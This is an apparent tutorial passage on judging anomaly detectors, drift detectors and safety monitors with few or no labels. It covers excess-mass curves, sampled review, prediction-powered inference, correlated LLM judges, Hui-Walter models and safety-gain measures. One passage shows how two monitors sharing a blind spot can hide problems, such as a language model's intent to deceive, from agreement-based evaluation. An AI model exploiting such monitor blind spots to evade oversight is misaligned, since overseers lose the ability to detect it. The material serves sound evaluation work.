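All of these scores use labels. Without labels, some testers use an internal measure, which rates an anomaly detector from the data and the detector's own scores. This measure is a proxy metric because it replaces the missing ground truth with an assumption about what anomalies look like.

Excess-mass (EM) and mass-volume (MV) curves assume that anomalies lie where data are sparse. Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, proposed the first of these as a way to judge how well a detector ranks examples by abnormality. Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, turned both curves into single numbers. Here a detector gives each possible input x a score s(x), and lower scores mean more abnormal. For any cut-off u, the inputs with s(x) ≥ u form a region that the detector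 treats as normal. A good detector should fit most of the data into a small region:

- MV(α) is the smallest volume of such a region that contains at least a share α of the data. Lower is better.
- EM(t) is the largest value, over all cut-offs, of the share of data in the region minus t times its volume. Higher is better.

Suppose readings run from 0 to 100, with 95% spread evenly between 40 and 50 and the rest spread evenly elsewhere. One detector treats readings near 45 as the most normal. Another wrongly treats low readings as the most normal, and a third gives every possible reading a random score. With one input, volume is just length:

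| Detector | MV(0.95) | EM(0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 45 is normal | 10 | 0.90 |
| Low is normal | 49.8 | 0.72 |
| Random | 95 | 0.50 |

The first detector covers 95% of the data with just the stretch from 40 to 50, so its EM is 0.95 − 0.005 × 10 = 0.90. The second must include almost everything from 0 to 50. Random scores scatter the region over the whole scale, so it takes 95% of the length to hold 95% of the data.

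Goix summarises the MV curve by the area under it for α from 0.9 to 0.999, and the EM curve by the area under it from t = 0 to the point where the curve falls to 0.9. Volumes are hard to estimate with many inputs, so for larger datasets Goix draws five inputs at random 50 times, computes the measure on each draw and averages the results.

The test compared three detectors pairwise on 12 labelled datasets, for a total of 36 comparisons. EM agreed with the ranking by area under the precision-recall curve on 29 of them (81%), and MV on 26 (72%). Coin tosses would agree on 18 on average. According to Goix's table, using the best single ranking of the three detectors for every dataset would agree on 20. EM therefore contained information about which detector was better, though 12 datasets is a small sample. Goix concluded that labels are almost unnecessary for evaluating anomaly detectors on continuous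 data.

On the Wilt dataset, EM favoured a detector whose area under the ROC curve was 0.325, well below the 0.5 expected from random scores. Goix suggests that the anomalies there may cluster close to the normal data, a case in which the measure's assumption fails.

### Internal measures against random choice

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. They combined eight types of detector with different settings to get 297 candidates, and applied each to 39 labelled datasets. They then used each internal measure to pick one candidate per dataset without the labels, and used the labels to score that choice by average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve.

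The comparison included two simple alternatives, which were to choose at random among the 297 candidates or to always use an isolation forest with random settings. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points it can isolate in a few splits as abnormal.

| How to choose the detector | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Excess mass | 0.322 |
| IREOS | 0.335 |
| Random choice | 0.342 |
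| Xie–Beni index | 0.354 |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 |

IREOS checks whether the points with high anomaly scores are also easy for a classifier to separate from the rest. The Xie–Beni index, borrowed from clustering, divides the scores into a high group and a low group and checks whether each group is compact and far from the other. None of these measures did significantly better than random choice, and all except IREOS did significantly worse than the isolation forest. IREOS also took more than 16 days on the largest dataset. (Measures based on agreement among detectors did beat random choice, but not the isolation forest.)

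The isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best candidate on each dataset, so selecting detectors with a measure that tracked their quality well would have left plenty of room to improve on it.

The result for excess mass may not apply to Goix's version. Goix measures the volume of a region of inputs, but as Ma and colleagues describe their calculation, they measured the length of a range of scores. Their version therefore tests whether the normal scores lie close together rather than where the data are dense. Stretching the scores also changes the result even if the ranking of points stays the same, which Goix designed the measure to avoid. This problem doesn't affect their findings on IREOS and the clustering indices.

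Ma and colleagues also point out that a detector that gives each point a 0 or a 1 at random would do well on a measure based only on scores. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 points are outliers, and the detector scores 50 random points as 1 and the rest as 0. The scores within each group are identical, so the Xie–Beni index is 0, its best possible value.

### Working out the chance level first

A tester could have caught the faults in both point adjustment and the Xie–Beni index by computing the expected score of random output before using either. The random output has to go through the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold and the number of runs. If the tester picks the best threshold for each real detector, the random detector should get its best threshold too. If the threshold is fixed, the random detector should flag as many points as the real one, as with random resets for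 drift detectors. In the worked example, randomly flagging 0.1% of points gives an adjusted F1 of only 0.17, compared with 0.77 for flagging 2%.

The score also depends on how the flags are grouped. Real detectors often flag several points in a row. Ten random runs of 20 points also contain 200 flags, but they would have an adjusted F1 of about 0.15. Isolated random flags show how badly a rule can fail, but a test of whether a particular detector beats chance should move that detector's own runs of flags to random places.

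Once the chance level is known, the tester can also subtract it. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for a VUS metric, whose chance level rises as the tolerance around each anomaly widens. If V is the score, the adjusted value is

(V − expected random V) / (maximum V − expected random V),

which has the same form as Cohen's kappa. If chance gives 0.77, a point-adjusted F1 of 0.90 becomes 0.13/0.23, or about 0.57.

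An internal measure must pass this check, but passing is not enough. Excess mass, as Goix defines it, gives random scores a low value, yet on Wilt it ranked a detector that was worse than chance above a better one. Only labels can reveal such a mistake, so anyone relying on an internal measure needs at least a few labelled examples from the same data.

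## Estimating error rates from a few labels or from agreement

When labeling every decision is impractical, a tester can estimate a monitor's error rates by having people check a small share of its decisions. The accuracy of the estimates depends as much on which decisions they check as on how many.

### Reviewing alarms and silences

Suppose a monitor screens 101,000 cases and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check every flagged case and confirm 900, so precision is 90%. Reviewing only the flagged cases can't determine recall, which also depends on how many problems remain among the 100,000 unflagged cases.

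The reviewers therefore check 200 unflagged cases at random and find no problems. If a share m of the unflagged cases were problems, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

At 95% confidence, the monitor may still have missed up to about 1,500 problems, so its recall could be as low as 900/(900 + 1,500), or 37.5%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the reviewers would have to rule out more than 100 misses, which means checking about 3,000 unflagged cases and finding no problems.

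*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows that labels can pass a precision check and still distort an analysis that uses them. It audits labels from a language model that marks job postings as remote or not. Precision was about 95% when checked against the text of the postings, and removing the false positives hardly changed the result of a regression on the labels. The remote jobs that the model missed distorted the result. The audit also breaks down the misses by pay and posting length, since two monitors with equal recall can miss very different cases.

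Measuring recall takes many labels when problems are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a scanner for records of AI agents at work, points out that only confirmed problems help to estimate recall. Measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 confirmed problems. If 1% of cases are problems, reviewers would have to check about 14,000 random cases to find that many.

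Reviewers can save effort by checking a larger share of the cases where they expect errors, such as those that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Each reviewed case then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If reviewers check one in five cases just below the threshold and one in 50 of the rest, a miss counts as five in the first group and 50 in the second.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this weighting with dividing the cases into groups and giving each group its proportional share of the reviews. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as well as 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller on most other datasets. On breast-cancer data, weighting without the groups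 did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

A weighted estimate can depend heavily on where the few misses turn up. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find documented pregnancies in police reports of car crashes. Reviewers found one miss, which came from a heavily sampled group and represented 4.9 reports. The 27 reports the model correctly passed over represented 1,477, or about 55 each. A miss among the lightly sampled reports could have counted about ten times as much. The reviewers found no false positives, but the paper acknowledges that 27 negative cases limit the false-positive rate only loosely. If those cases were a simple random sample, the rate could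 still be about 10%.

### Adding machine judgements

A language model can judge every case cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a few trusted labels to estimate the average mistake and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic estimator for an average or a share:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

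The first term is the machine's average judgement over N unlabelled cases. The second is its average error on n cases that also have a trusted label Y. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the machine's errors and σ²_f the variance of its judgements.

Suppose a monitor has raised 10,000 alarms, and a language model judges 70% of them correct. A person and the model both check another 200 alarms. The person confirms 120. The model accepts 116 of those and 26 that the person rejects, so it overstates precision by 22/200, or 11 points. The corrected estimate of precision is 70% − 11% = 59%, give or take 5.2 points. The person's labels alone would give 60%, give or take 6.8 points, and matching the narrower interval would take about 340 such labels.

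A model that judges alarms poorly can make the interval wider. If its judgements were random, with even odds for each alarm, the margin would be 9.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by giving the model's judgements a weight λ, chosen to reduce the variance. A weight of 1 gives the original estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves the model's judgements out.

The standard interval also fails when errors are very rare. If the person and the model agree on all 200 unflagged cases, the estimated variance of the errors is zero and the interval has almost no width. Yet they could still disagree on up to 1.5% of all unflagged cases, by the same calculation as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide other intervals that don't rely on a normal approximation, and a tester looking for rare misses should use one of those.

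In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a machine judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed, no matter how its errors are corrected. They found even smaller savings in their experiments. This limit probably matters for monitors too, since there is often no better judge for the cases that are hardest to label.

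All of this assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections of this kind on five real collections, revealing 5% to 40% of the human labels uniformly at random. If an operator's labels come from customer complaints, the sample is not random, and the correction may make the estimate worse.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

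Another correction starts from the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of true cases it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of false ones it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p̂ of all cases, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true share is

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges. If 5% of cases are positive, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 0.9 × 5% + 0.3 × 95% = 33% of them. The correction subtracts the false positive rate of 0.3 from 0.33 and divides by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which gives 0.03/0.6, or 5%.

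Lee and colleagues estimate that when the same judge accepts 30% of cases, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1. That seems optimistic, since their own formula gives about 360, split evenly between true and false cases. Even this case needs relatively few labels, because the corrected estimate is 0 and the interval can't extend below it. If the judge accepted half the cases, the same width would take nearly 900 labels.

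This method is attractive because a tester could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the proportion of true cases changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a case is true. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can be badly wrong when this condition fails.

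Suppose detectors A and B both have a precision of 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 on both, but its specificity is 0.6 on A's alarms and 0.7 on B's, so it accepts 58% of A's alarms and 54% of B's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on A gives 60% for A and 47% for B. The correction widens the false difference from four points to 13 because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is only 0.3 here.

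Fiedler found an even worse failure on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Assuming that judges had the same error rates on both models' answers produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. For one judge, q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The paper therefore advises measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. A tester who compares detectors should likewise label some alarms from each one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's true- and false-positive rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can let those rates vary between groups of cases, but the tester still has to know something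 about them.

### Working without any trusted labels

Epidemiologists often have two imperfect tests for a disease and no way to know who really has it. They estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement between the tests, whereas internal measures for anomaly detectors rate a detector from its own scores.

In the Hui–Walter model, two tests examine the same subjects in two populations. The unknowns are two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences (the share of subjects with the disease), six in total. Each population yields four counts: both tests positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four frequencies add up to 1, so three are free in each population, which makes six free frequencies for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for two positive results in population i:

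P(+, +) = Se₁ Se₂ pᵢ + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − pᵢ).

Here Se is sensitivity, Sp specificity and pᵢ prevalence. The other three equations follow the same pattern. Solving them requires three assumptions:

- The prevalence differs between the populations.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.
- The tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once a subject's true status is known, one test's result says nothing more about the other's.

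(The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which sick and healthy swap places, so the tester must assume that the tests do better than chance.)

Estimating error rates without ground truth takes a lot of data. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test needs about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points. If each animal's true infection status were known, about 320 infected animals would be enough.

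The Dawid–Skene model extends the idea to many judges and, with at least three, needs only one population. Fitting it usually starts with the majority vote on each case and uses those provisional answers to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error. The next step recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the judges that seem reliable, and both steps repeat until the estimates settle. The basic model also assumes conditional independence.

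### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Suppose two monitors each screen 100,000 cases at two sites. Problems make up 20% of cases at site 1 and 40% at site 2. Half of the problems at each site leave a visible trace, and each monitor flags 90% of those. The other half look harmless to both monitors, which flag them only 5% of the time, as they do with truly harmless cases. Apart from this blind spot, their errors are independent. The expected counts are:

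| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 8,325 | 16,400 |
| Only monitor A flags | 5,175 | 5,600 |
| Only monitor B flags | 5,175 | 5,600 |
| Neither flags | 81,325 | 72,400 |

The Hui–Walter equations fit these counts exactly, with the wrong answers:

| | Hui–Walter estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of each monitor | 90% | 47.5% |
| Specificity of each monitor | 95% | 95% |
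| Problems at site 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Problems at site 2 | 20% | 40% |

The model classifies the hidden problems as harmless because both monitors do. Since the fit is perfect, neither more data from these monitors nor a third monitor that misses the same problems would expose the mistake.

Epidemiologists know that conditional independence can fail. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does not assume it for two antibody tests that measure the same biological process, and adds terms for their dependence. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* explains that a third population gives nine free frequencies for seven unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for such terms. The extra terms would not settle this example, though, because the model without them already fits.

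Reviewing a random sample of the cases that neither monitor flags would expose the blind spot. At site 1, about 11% of these cases are problems, so reviewers who checked 200 would find about 22. This works only if the reviewers can recognise the hidden problems, which is harder if, say, the problem is a language model's intent to deceive.

Disagreement also sets a minimum on the number of errors. At site 1, the monitors disagree on 10,350 cases and one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one monitor made 5,175 or more errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning by finding every evaluation of a group of judges that is logically consistent with their answers, including evaluations with correlated errors. This can prove that a monitor is bad, but not that it is good. Each monitor actually made 14,500 errors at site 1, well above the minimum,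 and two monitors that always agreed could both be wrong about everything.

### How often model judges err together

Language-model judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time.

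If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But the panel also had only 2.0 effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

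Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that more accurate judges can be even more alike in their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the reference answers on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both judges would be wrong on about 5% of cases, so when one was wrong, the other would be wrong about 60% of the time.

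Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was less accurate than the three frontier models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so greater independence does not always make up for lower individual accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a consensus.

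### One detector's alarms as the reference for another

When nobody knows when drift occurred, some testers use another detector's alarms as a substitute for the true dates. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) does this to evaluate CDSeer, a detector built with the telecoms company Ericsson that needs labels for less than 1% of the data. CDSeer trains a second model on those labels and raises an alarm when the second model and the deployed model disagree more often.

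Three of the test streams (the electricity data, Nebraska weather and records of failed jobs at Google) had no drift dates. For these, Pham and colleagues used all the labels to run the Page–Hinkley test on the errors of a model that was never retrained, and treated the test's alarms as the true drifts. They argued that these alarms are reliable, and on three streams with known drifts, all of the test's alarms were correct. But the test missed half of the drifts on two of those streams, so the reference drifts probably leave out many real ones.

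A detector that finds more drifts than the reference then looks worse. Suppose a stream has four drifts and the reference contains only two of them. A perfect detector raises four alarms and gets a precision of 50%, while a detector that misses the same two drifts as the reference gets 100%. CDSeer may benefit from this, since it uses the Page–Hinkley test internally to decide when disagreements have increased. Pham and colleagues don't mention this among the threats to their results.

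These are the scores against the reference, with precision before recall. ECHO is an earlier detector that also tries to save labels:

| Stream | Page–Hinkley, with retraining | ECHO | CDSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 58% / 64% | 11% / 82% | 30% / 73% |
| Nebraska weather | 67% / 67% | 7% / 100% | 15% / 80% |
| Google jobs | 69% / 54% | 1% / 75% | 18% / 36% |

The Page–Hinkley test itself recovers only 54% to 67% of the reference alarms, although they come from the same test on the same streams. This is because the model now retrains at each alarm, which changes its later errors and therefore the later alarms. The reference alarms thus depend partly on the one frozen model used to generate them, and the scores measure how closely a detector's alarms match those of Page–Hinkley on that model. The scores are useful to an operator who wants a substitute for Page–Hinkley that needs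 fewer labels, but they don't measure how many drifts CDSeer found.

A few labels around each disputed alarm would be more informative. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, 200 labelled examples from before the alarm and 200 from after it are usually enough to show the change. To find missed changes, the tester has to make the same comparison at random times when neither detector fired.

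## Judging a safety monitor by what happens to the system it guards

A runtime monitor checks a machine as it runs and can stop or override it. It might reject a landing site that a drone's vision system has chosen, or brake a car whose camera image looks corrupted. Because such a monitor acts on its alarms, testers can judge it by its effects. If a simulated car crashes in 50 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in 20 of 1,000 with it, the monitor is useful, even if nobody has checked whether its alarms were correct.

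Effects also show which errors matter. A car will usually drive past safely if it overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement, but it may hit one it overlooks in the road. A score that counts each oversight as one missed error gives both the same weight.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors for neural networks look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that detecting such inputs is only a proxy for detecting the network's errors. One network classified 93.7% of ordinary test photos correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them moderately. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photos and no others would mostly reject correct answers, and it would miss the errors on the ordinary photos.

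In a simulation on three image collections, a perfect detector of unusual inputs typically missed more than 7% of a network's errors when the unusual photos showed objects the network had not been trained to recognize. It missed more errors when the photos were distorted or contained deliberate attacks, and in those cases it also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

Even the 7% probably overstates the detector's performance, because it depends on how common unusual inputs are in the test. Suppose the network is always wrong about unfamiliar objects and wrong on 6.3% of other photos. A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar objects would find 94% of the network's errors if half the photos showed such objects, but only 14% if 1% did, which seems more realistic for a deployed system.

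The proxy can also favour the wrong monitor. Among six real monitors, Outside-the-Box found the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at finding unusual inputs.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Finding errors is still a step away from preventing harm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore compare three versions of the same system: one with the model alone, one with the model and its monitor, and one with a perfect model. Each version gets a safety return S, which adds up how safe the system is from that moment on, and a mission return M, which adds up its progress. Averaged over the situations the system should handle,

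safety gain = S(monitored) − S(alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect) − S(monitored)

availability cost = M(alone) − M(monitored).

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so reporting both shows how large that hazard is but adds no information about which monitor is safer.

The tester has to define the returns, and this choice can change the verdict. Guerin and colleagues scored two monitors both as error detectors and by what happened to the system:

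| Test | What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking for a pedestrian | Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| | Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone making an emergency landing | Unsafe candidate sites | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| | Safety of the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

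In the car test, a simulated pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and lost pixels. Evaluated as an error detector, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little drawback, but in the simulated drives it prevented half the accidents and kept the car stationary for an extra 80% of the run.

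The loss is so large because the simulated car never restarts after an emergency stop. A false alarm in an early frame counts as one error in 220 frames, but the car loses all the frames that follow. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose much less. The safety figures are also uncertain because they correspond to only about eight accidents in 53 runs, four of which the monitor prevented.

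The drone's monitor re-examines candidate landing sites at higher resolution and rejects those that seem to contain roads or buildings. If it rejects them all, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor caught 80% of unsafe candidates, but that figure leaves out the good sites it rejected. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with a worse one, so the monitor removed only a third of the hazard from the final landing sites (0.108 out of 0.320).

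### Four monitors and a thousand runs

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 runs, of which 50 would end in a crash if not stopped. A stopped run causes no harm but achieves nothing. Monitor A stops 30 of the runs that would crash and 40 that would have been safe. Of three other monitors, one stops every run, one stops none, and one stops 7% of runs at random, the same share as A.

| | Never stops | Random, 7% | Monitor A | Always stops |
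|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 0 | 3.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Safe runs lost | 0 | 66.5 | 40 | 950 |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.0035 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Residual hazard | 0.050 | 0.0465 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.0665 | 0.040 | 0.950 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 88.7% | 94% | 5% |
| Precision | undefined | 5% | 43% | 5% |
| Recall | 0% | 7% | 60% | 100% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

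The monitor that always stops the machine scores best on safety gain, residual hazard and recall, but it makes the machine useless. The monitor that never stops it has the lowest availability cost and even beats monitor A on the share of correct decisions, because crashes are rare. Monitor A scores best on precision and F1. Random stopping scores best on nothing, but reporting only that it prevented some crashes could make it look helpful.

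To choose between them, an operator has to decide how many lost runs are as bad as one crash. Monitor A is better than no monitor if that number is more than 40/30, or about 1.3. Always stopping prevents 20 more crashes than A but loses 910 more runs, so it is better than A if the number is more than 910/20, or about 46. If crashes are that bad, the machine shouldn't run at all until someone improves it. Random stopping is never the best choice, because it beats no monitor only if the number is more than 19, and then always stopping is better still.

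*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which proposes a safety architecture for autonomous vehicles, reports both collisions and the share of routes completed. Reporting both prevents a monitor that always stops the vehicle from looking good, because it would complete no routes.

### Stops that cause accidents

The example assumes that stopping is harmless, which is untrue for aircraft and often for cars. Suppose one stop in 20 causes an accident. Monitor A's 70 stops then cause 3.5 accidents on average, raising the total from 20 to 23.5. Always stopping causes 50 accidents, as many as occur with no monitor.

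Aviation has a standard measure that includes such harm, the risk ratio. It is the probability of a near mid-air collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without one. The ratio would be 0.47 for Monitor A and 1 for always stopping. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) splits it into one part for near-collisions that the avoidance manoeuvre failed to prevent and another for those it caused. For Monitor A, these parts are 0.43 and 0.04.

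Even this measure relies on a proxy, the near-collision. According to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a near-collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and fewer than one in ten are thought to end in a collision. Evaluators also count alerts in encounters that pose no danger, because pilots who get too many may stop trusting the system.

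### Runway images and random rejection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the three measures to a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor checks that the aircraft is within its specified approach path, another checks simple image properties such as brightness, and a third checks the network's internal features.

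They didn't include random rejection, but it is easy to add. A monitor that rejects a given share of images at random should catch the same share of errors on average, so its expected safety gain is 0.202 times its rejection rate.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Safety gain | Safety gain of random rejection | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.159 |
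| Image properties | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.150 |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.311 |

On these images, only the monitor of internal features clearly beats chance. Dario and colleagues take the fact that the monitors' gains nearly add up as evidence that they complement each other, but the gains of three independent random monitors would nearly add up too. (A rule about the approach path may still be worth enforcing for other reasons.)

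They then corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and other faults. In five of the 15 conditions, the safety gain and availability cost of the image-properties monitor add up to 1, which means it rejected every image. Its residual hazard was therefore 0, the same perfect score as always stopping in the worked example. Under moderate blur, the network was still right on 58% of the images the monitor rejected. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare, which is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land.

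### What nobody sees after a stop

All of these scores require knowing what would have happened without the monitor. In deployment, an operator using Monitor A would see 70 stopped runs, 20 crashes and 910 safe runs. The 70 stops might have prevented anywhere from 0 to 70 crashes. With a monitor that stops every run, the operator would see no crashes and have no evidence that the machine had ever been dangerous.

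Social scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Comparing crash rates before and after installing a monitor doesn't solve the problem either, because routes, weather and software may have changed too.

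In simulation, a tester can run the same scenario with and without the monitor. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) did this with 54 driving scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe, so any failures in the other runs came from perception. With the learned perception model, only nine were safe. A runtime correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and kept the nine safe. If a safe run scores 1 and an unsafe run scores 0, the safety gain is 33/54, or 0.61, and the residual hazard is 12/54, or 0.22.

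The results carry over to the road only if the simulator behaves like the real world and the scenarios resemble those the car will meet. Most scenarios here were dangerous, so they provide little evidence about needless interventions in ordinary driving. Even with no disruptions in nine safe runs, the true disruption rate could be as high as 28%.

**Replay.** A tester can also return to a recorded moment and try a different action. When a human test driver takes over from one of its self-driving cars, Waymo simulates the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened and checks for a collision (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). The result depends on Waymo's models, and the company acknowledges that future models may give different results. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough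 alone, and that the company checks its simulator's assumptions on closed courses.

Replay is more reliable when the tester can restore the complete state, as in a simulator or a software environment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed language-model agents to a chosen step, kept only replays that matched the original run, and then tried every available action from there. Chance still affected what happened next, and when they repeated the actions five times, the best one changed in 4% to 8% of cases. Recorded sensor data from a real drive are more limited, because the recorded traffic can't react to a stop that didn't happen during the drive.

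In **shadow running**, the monitor raises alarms without acting on them, and the tester records what happens. For Monitor A, this would reveal the 30 correct alarms, the 40 false ones and the 20 missed crashes. It wouldn't show whether stopping would have worked, so the tester has to assume that or test it separately. Shadow running also lets every crash happen, so it is more suitable for a warehouse robot that drops boxes than for an aircraft. If a human driver intervenes to prevent crashes, the tester again can't see what would have happened. Simulation avoids these problems. *EvoEye* (2026) scores driving monitors by the share of warnings that correctly indicate an impending collision, which a tester can determine directly only if the car drives on after the warning.

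**Randomised activation.** The system can ignore a small, random share of alarms. The tester can then use the outcomes to estimate what would have happened after the other alarms had the system ignored them too. Random resets can be used similarly to test drift detectors. If the system ignores one in ten of Monitor A's alarms, the tester sees seven ignored alarms per 1,000 runs, and about three of them end in a crash. Estimating A's precision with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 98 ignored alarms, which means 14,000 runs and 42 crashes that A would have prevented.

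This method assumes that one run doesn't affect another and that nobody behaves differently when the system ignores an alarm. It measures the average effect of stopping but can't identify which stops prevented a crash. If runs crash equally often whether the system stops or ignores the alarm, stopping may do nothing, or it may prevent as many crashes as it causes.

An easier alternative is to use differences that already exist between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) discusses research that compares strict and lenient judges whose cases were assigned more or less by chance. An operator could similarly assign strict or lenient alarm thresholds to vehicles at random. The operator could then see what happens when lenient vehicles continue through alarms that would stop strict ones, but not what would have happened in cases where both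 stop.

When none of these designs is possible, experts can estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose treatment decisions prevented anyone from observing whether they would have recovered. It keeps these cases separate from those with known outcomes, which seems wise because the experts may share the mistaken beliefs that led to the decisions.

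### When an accurate alarm isn't worth acting on

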